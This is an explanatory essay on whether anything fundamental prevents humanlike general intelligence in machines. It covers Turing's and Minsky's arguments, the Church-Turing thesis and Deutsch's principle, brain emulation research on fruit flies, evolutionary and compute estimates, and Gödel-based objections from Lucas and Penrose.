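# Whether anything fundamental prevents humanlike general intelligence in machines: the argument from the separate parts of the mind

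## The claim and the picture of the mind as a set of blocks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical machine that could learn and perform well across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. Researchers disagree about how to define it precisely and when anyone will build it. Whether such a machine is possible is a separate, older question. Many researchers think that nothing in physics, mathematics or biology rules it out.

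People often argue for this view by picturing the mind as a puzzle made of blocks, such as memory, language, perception and planning. Machines already do some of these things well, and the missing blocks look like familiar kinds of engineering problems. People conclude that if every block is solvable, the whole puzzle is too. The puzzle is an image rather than a named theory, and it has no known inventor, but the reasoning behind it goes back at least to 1950.

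### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The mind is a physical process, and it needs nothing that a machine cannot have.
2. The mind divides into components, meaning single abilities such as memory or reasoning.
3. Engineers have solved each component, or it looks as though they can.
4. Engineers can assemble the components into one system that acts well on whole tasks.

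The conclusion is that humanlike general intelligence is possible in machines.

Physics, neuroscience and the theory of computation supply most of the evidence on step 1. Its critics answer mainly with theorems from mathematical logic and with claims about what living bodies have that machines lack. The evidence on step 2 comes largely from psychologists, who have measured how human abilities vary together for more than a century, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligence can be divided into such parts. Test results for current AI systems bear on step 3. The useful evidence for step 4 is how well a system does on long tasks that need several abilities at once.

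The argument depends more on step 1 than the picture of blocks suggests. If a mind needs nothing that a machine cannot have, then a machine with a mind's abilities is possible in principle, and it hardly matters whether the mind comes in blocks. Steps 2 to 4 concern whether people have a practical way to build such a machine. Someone could accept step 1, reject step 2, and still expect success from end-to-end training, in which engineers train one system on the whole task instead of building parts and connecting them.

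Step 3 also combines a report that engineers have solved some components with a forecast that others look solvable. Tests can check the report, but the forecast is a matter of judgement, and early judgements in this field were often wrong. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

### What the conclusion claims

A humanlike machine has the same spread of abilities as a person, in comparable balance, though it need not work internally the way a brain does. A human-level machine matches human performance on a stated set of tasks, whatever its balance of abilities. A chess program can play better than any person and have no other ability. A system that passed a long list of professional exams but could not remember yesterday's conversation would be human-level on the exams without being humanlike.

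The mathematician Alan Turing encountered a similar distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing conceded that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as a person. A machine might also do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so it could lose the game and still have general intelligence.

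The argument from the blocks is about ability and leaves open whether machines could be conscious. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think. He agreed that there is some mystery about consciousness but did not think it had to be solved before asking what machines can do. If some ability required consciousness, and machines could not be conscious, that would count against step 1, and engineers would presumably find a component they could never get to work.

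### Three meanings of "barrier"

Writers on AGI use the word "barrier" for at least three things, and only one of them would make the conclusion false.

A fundamental barrier is a logical, mathematical or physical reason why no machine could do something. Turing proved in the 1930s that some tasks face such a barrier. They are not computable, which means that no fixed list of exact instructions can complete them in a finite number of steps, however much time and memory are available. For any computer, there are yes-or-no questions about how machines behave that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Whether this matters for humanlike machines depends on whether people have the same limit.

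A project that no law of nature forbids can also be impractical because it would take too long. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a machine can solve any problem with checkable answers by trying all possible answers in order, but they dismissed the method as inefficient. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, made the same point about random trial and error, which can eventually do anything but might need "a million billion trillion years". A design for a mind that worked only on that scale would technically satisfy the argument but have no practical use.

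Most often, though, "barrier" means a problem that nobody has solved yet, as it does in Roitblat's *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). Roitblat argues that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach AGI because people still supply the well-structured problems, the model design and the training data, and because the models treat every problem as one of learning patterns in language. If that is right, it is a serious criticism of present methods, but it gives no reason why a different method would fail.

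### Turing's list and his onion

Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and guessed that their confidence came from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. Nearly all of them are ugly, serve one narrow purpose and are useless for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits came from the very small storage of the machines people knew.

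Turing then answered some of the items separately. A machine that draws conclusions from evidence will sometimes draw wrong ones, so machines can make mistakes. A program can help to write its own programs, or predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and in that sense it can be the subject of its own thought. Turing called any attempt to make a machine enjoy strawberries idiotic, but he thought the item mattered because the lack of shared pleasures might make friendship between people and machines harder. One missing ability can therefore lead to another, which is a problem for a picture of the mind as a set of independent blocks.

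These replies weaken the case against machines without showing that machines can do the things on the list. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he compared the mind to an onion. When people find an operation of the mind that they can explain in purely mechanical terms, they say it is only a skin covering the real mind and strip it off. They then find another skin underneath and strip that off too. Turing asked whether this peeling ever reaches the real mind or only a last skin with nothing inside, in which case the whole mind is mechanical.

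Turing did not claim that the onion analogy proved anything, and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment. He was right to be cautious, because nobody knows in advance that every layer will come off, and a believer in a hidden core can always place it one layer further down. Turing had noticed this habit. When he described a method by which a machine could do something supposedly impossible, people tended to find the method "rather base" and were not impressed.

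The onion also supports less of the argument than the blocks do. It bears only on step 1, whether the mind is mechanical throughout, and not on whether the layers would work separately or whether anyone could put them back together. Turing proposed to build a machine by programming the mind of a child and then educating it, rather than by building one ability at a time. He had already explored this idea in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report first published in 1968. He estimated that sixty programmers might write out an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they wasted nothing, and he wanted a faster method.

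### The Dartmouth conjecture and Minsky's tower

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 turned the same optimism into a research plan. Its four signatories, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, asked for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956. Dartmouth College's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes the project as the birth of the field. The plan rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposers thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of existing machines, more than any lack of machine capacity. They expected to make a significant advance on at least one of their problems that summer.

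"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" lists seven topics: automatic computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, the theory of how large a calculation must be, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness in creative thought. Some of these are abilities and others are tools, so the list is only partly a division of the mind. None of the topics covers how to make the abilities work together. The proposal's conjecture that a machine can be made to simulate every aspect of intelligence also leaves this out, since it could be true of separate machines even if no single machine had all the abilities.

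Minsky later gave that gap much attention. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) explains thinking as the joint work of many small processes, which he called agents. In the section *The World of Blocks*, a child stacks toy blocks into a tower. An agent named Builder does this by setting off simpler agents. Find locates a block and Grasp takes hold of it. See has to recognise blocks in poor light or when something half hides them, and Move has to guide the hand without hitting the tower. Minsky required that no agent itself be intelligent, because otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess "machine" that had a person hidden inside. Wherever an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones.

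Applying the rule all the way down leaves no agent that knows how to build a tower, although the agents build one together. Minsky concluded that a theory must explain how the agents are related as well as what each one does. In his example, Find sees a block under the top of the tower and Grasp takes it. Both have done their jobs, but the tower falls. He also warned that ordinary common sense conceals "almost countless different skills", which makes a picture of the mind as about ten blocks look very coarse.

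In his 1982 essay Minsky applied similar reasoning to genius. He thought an outstanding mind differed from others only in its unusual combination of abilities, "none very special by itself". But he added that creative people must have unconscious administrative skills that knit together the many things they know, so even here the combination needs something extra. In the same essay he answered people who say that computers cannot do a thing because they have no feelings or thoughts. He suggested they say instead that computers cannot do it because they can only run enormously complicated processes, possibly millions of them at once, which makes the objection sound much weaker. Minsky concluded that nobody yet knew the limits of computers, and that ideas about the human mind were just as primitive. That ignorance is weak support for either answer to the question of whether machines can have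 humanlike intelligence.

### How current systems work

Most AI systems now use neural networks. A neural network is software in which many simple units, arranged in layers, pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network for images, whose first layers may detect edges while deeper layers combine the edges into patterns such as faces. These features come from training rather than from a programmer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes.

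A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers first train it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then train it further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools, partly by rewarding good answers. Minsky used the word "agent" for the smallest parts of a working system, but it now means a whole system, in which a language model runs in a loop that lets it take actions, see the results and continue towards a goal.

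A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people. Step 3 relies heavily on benchmarks, which are imperfect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use. Some models' training data included test questions, and many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks.

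### A recent version of the argument

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, make the argument in almost exactly the form of the puzzle, and even use the phrase "puzzle pieces". They start from a definition of AGI that Khoja helped write. It divides the mind into ten broad abilities, compares a system with a well-educated adult on each, and weights the ten scores equally in a total. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

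Khoja and Hiscott then judge whether closing each gap would take routine research and engineering, a standard breakthrough on the scale of the first models that reasoned in steps, or a shift that reshapes the field. They expect routine work to be enough for visual reasoning, hearing, speed and the tendency to make up facts. They expect continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience after training, to take a standard breakthrough. Both models scored zero on it. Khoja put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

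Every gap on this list is an unsolved problem, and none is a fundamental barrier. The scores are more than a year old, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. The scoring method deserves more attention than the scores. The ten abilities are weighted equally, so a system with perfect marks on nine of them and no lasting memory would score 90%, yet it would be a very odd mind. Khoja and Hiscott themselves remark that the full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. A cognitive profile reports each ability separately, so it shows gaps that a total hides. Researchers call a profile jagged when it is far above human level on some abilities and far below it on others.

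Khoja and Hiscott also report a result that makes the blocks look less separate. When an engineer enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse. Khoja and Hiscott take this as a sign that the models' trouble lies more in perception than in reasoning. If they are right, step 3 becomes easier, because engineers would have one fault to repair instead of two, but a low reasoning score can also result from a fault in a different block. The scheme has an entry for each of ten abilities but none for how well they work together.

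## Why physics and biology suggest that such a machine is possible

Three arguments support the premise that a machine can have everything a mind needs. They start from the theory of computation, the prospect of copying a brain in software, and the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. All three assume that the brain is a purely physical system, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks an immaterial soul does part of its work.

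### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. He modelled it on a clerk calculating with pencil and paper. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that such a machine can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. Logicians accept it largely because several of them defined rule-following calculation in very different ways, and all the definitions covered exactly the same functions. Turing also showed that one universal machine can do the work of all the others if it has the right program. Apart from their limited memory, modern computers are universal in this sense.

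People often conclude from the Church-Turing thesis that a computer can simulate a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls this a widespread mistake and finds it in the work of John Searle and of Paul and Patricia Churchland. The thesis is about what a clerk can do by rote, and a brain might do something else. For example, no Turing machine can sort all programs into those that eventually stop and those that run forever. An imaginary machine that did each step in half the time of the step before could do it, because it would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time and could therefore check whether any program ever stops.

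Nobody knows how to build anything like that, but physics has not been shown to forbid every such device. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

### Deutsch's physical principle

The physicist David Deutsch closed much of this gap by considering what the laws of physics allow instead of what a clerk can do. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell it apart from the original. If the original behaves randomly, the computer must produce each result with the same probability. A computer works by finite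 means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part of it, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

Turing's machine cannot meet this requirement in classical physics, where quantities such as position vary continuously. A classical system therefore has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them, so a Turing machine can only approximate it. Deutsch designed a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It would do some tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but it can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. If Deutsch is right, a brain that relied on quantum effects might be very slow to simulate on an ordinary computer, but it would not be doing anything uncomputable.

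An approximation of the brain is probably enough for humanlike intelligence, because a machine only needs to do what some person could do, not duplicate everything a particular person does. In 1950, Turing considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. He agreed that a digital computer could not predict exactly what a continuous machine would do, but said that it could give the right sort of answers with about the right probabilities, so an interrogator would not notice the difference.

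Deutsch regarded the principle as a claim about nature that could turn out to be false. No single observation could refute it, because nobody could check all the infinitely many programs that might simulate a puzzling system. The conservation of energy has a similar status. But physicists would give up the principle if a theory that contradicted it kept passing its tests. Deutsch's example is a theory predicting that some device can decide, within a fixed time, whether any given program will stop. An ordinary computer could run the programs and might show that the device was wrong. If it never did, and the theory also succeeded elsewhere, physicists would have reason to doubt the principle.

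### From physics to the brain

The brain is a finite physical system. If a universal computer can simulate any such system, it can simulate a brain, and the simulation, given suitable senses and a body, would respond as a person would. So some program would give a computer a person's abilities.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of the argument when he received an honorary degree from the University of Toronto in June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him: "The brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. The argument does not need the brain to be a computer, however. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022) separates the question of whether cognition is computable from the question of whether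 brains compute. He expects that cognition is computable, even if brains turn out to work in some other way. Similarly, engineers simulate jet engines on computers even though a jet engine is not a computer.

Rapaport argues that a computer running a program for arithmetic really does arithmetic, and that cognition is like arithmetic in this respect. On this view, a simulated brain would really think, even though a simulated jet engine produces no thrust. That seems right for reasoning or planning, where the result is a piece of information. Physical skills also need a body for the program to control.

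Rapaport puts the burden of proof on those who doubt that cognition is computable. Rapaport argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a mathematical or logical proof could show that cognition is not computable, and decades of failing to write the right program are not such a proof. The model is Turing's proof that no program can sort all programs into those that stop and those that do not, which assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Philosophers have tried to prove something similar about the mind, mostly starting from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but none of their attempts has won general acceptance.

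Rapaport adds that such a proof may be impossible for now, because "cognition" is an informal word and mathematical proofs require exact definitions. For the same reason, nobody can prove that cognition is computable. Supporters have to show it by building programs that have each cognitive ability, one at a time.

Asking for a purely mathematical proof is a little too strict. Deutsch's imaginary device suggests that experiments could also refute the case for computability, by showing that neurons carry out some process that mathematicians already know to be uncomputable. No experiment has shown this, and it would surprise most neuroscientists, but the possibility means that the case depends partly on future findings in physics and biology.

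Even a complete success might not lead to a practical machine. Rapaport's example is perfect chess, which is computable, but computing the full tree of games would take more space and time than the universe has. Chess programs still play extremely well by using imperfect methods that are good enough, and Rapaport thinks a machine with humanlike intelligence might have to do the same.

### What copying a brain would take

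Deutsch's principle implies that a program for a brain exists but gives no way to find it. Whole brain emulation is a proposal to find it by copying a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs by the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. They use "simulation" for a model that only matches the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it did not.

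Researchers first record a living animal's neurons while it perceives and acts. They may also switch particular neurons on or off to see what changes. Then they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. AI software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, programmers turn the diagram into a running model, adjust the model until it matches the recordings, and connect it to a robot or a virtual body.

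The argument that humanlike machines could be built by copying the brain assumes that some finite level of detail is enough, that instruments can capture it, and that computers can run a copy that detailed. Nobody would have to understand how the brain produces its abilities, because a good enough copy would have them anyway.

Every stage has improved greatly since Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for the field in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But by late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections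 was one cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### The fruit fly model and its tests

The most informative results so far come from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from a connectome of the adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals that reach it, gradually loses the charge they leave, and fires when the charge crosses a threshold. The connection strengths came from the connectome, and other software predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. The researchers could adjust only one number, the effect of a single connection on the next neuron.

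In every run, when researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in 1 run out of 100, so the behaviour depended on the actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model on live flies, genetically modified so that light would switch on chosen neurons. They activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those had one. The overall accuracy is about 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. Getting 10 of 11 positive predictions right by luck is much harder.

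The model's mistakes are useful too, because they point to what it leaves out. Live flies need a type of neuron called Usnea to start feeding, but in the model it made no difference. A follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. The model also missed the effect of a type called Phantom, which probably works by silencing another neuron that holds feeding back. Model neurons are inactive until something excites them, so when the researchers activated Phantom alone, there was no activity for it to silence.

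### Newer results, and a worm that walks like a fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes connecting this brain model to a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. The company, whose team includes Shiu, acknowledges many limitations. The walking comes from separate controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies, and the brain model only steers them through a handful of neurons. Staff chose by hand how strongly those neurons affect the body. The visual system runs but barely influences what the fly does, and learning is largely missing.

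Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why lifelike movement is weak evidence in such cases. They connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the trained network, not the connectome. Shiu's experiments are better evidence for emulation than Eon's video because they tested specific predictions about neurons in real flies.

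Copying the brain alone may also not be enough. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a June 2026 map of how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. The map suggests that local circuits, rather than a single centre in the brain, control much of the fly's behaviour. This makes emulation a larger job, but the circuits are as physical as the brain, so they raise no new problem of principle.

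In September 2026 a group led by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and say that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Turning a map into a model also requires working out how the neurons behave.

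Stanford researchers are trying a different route. They plan to collect data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it, though questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, such a model would be a simulation unless it also reproduced the causes inside the brain.

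### Does the brain have a program to copy?

When IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation in 2009, an essay in The New Atlantis objected to the assumptions behind the whole project. Engineers build computers in layers, so that a program depends on the processor's instructions and not on the physics underneath. The same program can therefore run on very different hardware, and someone copying it can ignore that physics. Nobody designed the brain, and it may have no level below which the details stop mattering. The IBM researchers modelled only the neuron's electrical signal and gave no reason for treating everything else inside the neuron as irrelevant. If they were wrong, small errors in each neuron could add up to large errors in behaviour.

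A physicist replied in the comments that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a powerful enough computer can simulate it, whether or not it has layers. The physicist added that neurons are so noisy that their exact chemistry cannot matter much to what the brain does. The essay's author answered that nobody knows which details are noise. Both have a point. If no clean layer exists, an emulation has to model finer detail, perhaps individual molecules, and may need an absurd amount of computing power. That would make emulation impractical, but it would not be a fundamental barrier.

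The fly experiments give some evidence about which details matter. Wiring and the sign of each connection were enough to predict most of a feeding circuit, but the chemistry of one neuron, Usnea, could not safely be left out of the model. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle how much detail is necessary.

Turing raised another difficulty in his 1950 paper, which philosophers now call Turing's wager. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried, and suggested that a thousand years would not be enough for a machine of this kind. If even a small program is that hard to infer from its behaviour, inferring the program of a brain from what a person says and does looks hopeless.

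Turing used the example to defend the idea of thinking machines. Some critics argued that people cannot be machines because nobody can write down the rules that govern their behaviour. Turing replied that rules can exist and still be practically impossible to find from outside, so failing to find them does not show that they don't exist.

Researchers trying to emulate a brain can study its wiring as well as its behaviour. They can also switch single neurons on and off, which reveals causes that observation alone would miss. So far, this only partly answers the wager's objection to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, and that many different models can fit the same passive recordings. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues reviewed the wager in 2017 and still found Turing's pessimism persuasive. But the wager doesn't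 prevent anyone from building an intelligent machine if it need not run the same program as a brain.

### What evolution adds

The existence of people shows that matter can be intelligent. The argument from evolution, which the philosopher David Chalmers set out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), is about how hard intelligence is to make. Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without understanding or planning. Human designers can plan, learn from mistakes and borrow ideas from the human brain. If evolution could produce intelligence this way, designers should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster.

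The argument is weak where it infers that intelligence cannot be very hard to produce because evolution produced it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in a billion billion planets that have life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and everyone who ever wondered about the question would live on a planet where evolution had succeeded, just as people on Earth do. They would see this success whether intelligence was easy to evolve or almost impossible, so the success on Earth is little evidence of which is true. This is called an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from places where there is someone to observe it.

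The strength of this objection depends on how people should reason from their own existence. On one view, they should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, and then the objection has nearly full force. On a rival view, a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. Intelligence is common on those theories, so evolution on Earth again suggests that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and both have some very strange consequences.

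Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that the selection effect does not undermine. Octopuses and crows solve problems and learn flexibly, though their ancestors separated from the human line hundreds of millions of years ago. The selection effect guarantees that observers find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in these separate lineages. So the later steps towards intelligence, from simple nervous systems to clever animals, were probably not wildly improbable. Earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, could still have been wildly improbable, but designers do not need to repeat them. The step from clever animals to human language and science happened only once on Earth, so octopuses and crows provide little evidence about how likely it was.

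### How much computation brains and evolution used

Several people have tried to quantify these arguments. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The following figures are rough and depend on assumptions that were current at the time of each estimate.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain would require about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if a model needs to include only the firing of neurons and the connections between them, and about 10²² if it must also include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that simple models of a mouse's brain need around 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top chip was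 then fast enough for this but had too little memory. With the same amount of computation per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, although human neurons may well need more computation than a mouse's.

A machine might need less computation to match what the brain does than to copy how the brain does it. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough for a machine to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

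Repeating evolution would take far more computation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 reached about 3 × 10¹⁶. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP for all of evolution, which is near the low end of Bostrom's range when both are in the same units. The selection effect also matters here, because if Earth was lucky, a single rerun would probably fail, and the total would have to include all the failed runs.

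### Engineers are not evolution

Engineers would not need to run a search like evolution's if they designed the intelligent program themselves, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks they will. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against the popular view that an automated search will do the real design work and produce a program its makers do not understand, as evolution produced the brain. Engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and by building and testing things, not by breeding generations of candidates.

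Byrnes compared the human genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system. Learning within one lifetime then corresponds to training, and evolution corresponds to the programmers. Automated search suits things that are quick to test and extremely complicated, such as the thousands of details that distinguish a picture of a truck from other pictures. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run, so testing millions of them takes an enormous amount of computing, but they rest on a few general principles that people can work out. Byrnes noted that people had designed all the well-known learning algorithms.

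Some researchers, including Jeff Clune, do want to automate much of the search. Byrnes also conceded that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had in a sense learned how to learn during training, although he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Byrnes's argument is strongest as a criticism of using evolution to predict how AGI will arrive. It barely weakens Chalmers's argument, which already assumes that designers have better methods than evolution. It also makes the huge estimates for rerunning evolution seem less relevant to what building a machine would require.

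### Possible at what price, and by what route

These arguments do not show when such a machine could be built, how much it would cost, or which method would work. They are equally compatible with a scanned brain, a language model with better memory, and a design nobody has thought of.

The arguments from physics and biology also give little support to the idea that the mind is a set of separate parts. A successful emulation of a brain would remember, speak and plan because the original brain did, and its makers could have copied every neuron without knowing which ones were responsible for memory or language. Evolution also produced human intelligence without working through a list of abilities.

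## Arguments that machines cannot get there, and the replies

If people have some ability that no machine could have, then step 1 of the argument is false, and the case from physics and evolution must contain a mistake. Critics have looked for such an ability in mathematical insight, the unpredictability of living systems, learning, and people's sense of what matters. Some claim that humanlike machines are impossible in principle. Others claim only that building one would take too long, or that present methods will not produce one.

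### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated exactly enough that a computer could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it can prove every truth about whole numbers. He also gave a recipe for constructing, for any such system F, a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, which means that G is true.

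In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. He supposed that some machine does. Because the machine follows fixed rules, everything it can prove belongs to some formal system F, and it cannot prove G. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the machine does not match the mathematician. The same reasoning applies to any other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in the still unknown physics that connects gravity with quantum theory.

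The argument requires the mathematician to see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency, so the mathematician does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent. A mathematician could plausibly know this about a small, familiar system. But this F has to contain everything a mathematician could ever establish, and nobody has a way to check a system like that for contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out.

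Even very careful people contradict themselves. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction. Lucas thought that such cases were only slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a program can also revise what it has asserted, and a program that makes and corrects mistakes does not have to behave like one consistent system. Turing had explained in a 1947 lecture that the theorems limit machines that never make mistakes, and he saw no reason to require an intelligent machine to be infallible.

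In 1994 Penrose tried to do without an outside check on F. Suppose mathematicians accept that F captures their methods. They trust those methods, so they must trust F, and also a larger system that adds the statement "our methods are F". They then have to accept the larger system's Gödel statement. But they reached that Gödel statement by applying their methods to the added statement, so the larger system should be able to prove it, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot. Penrose concluded that F does not capture their methods. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is to assume that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mathematicians are machines.

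In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested another possibility, that people are machines but cannot find out which machines they are. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. He thought he could prove only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but knew he had not excluded the second.

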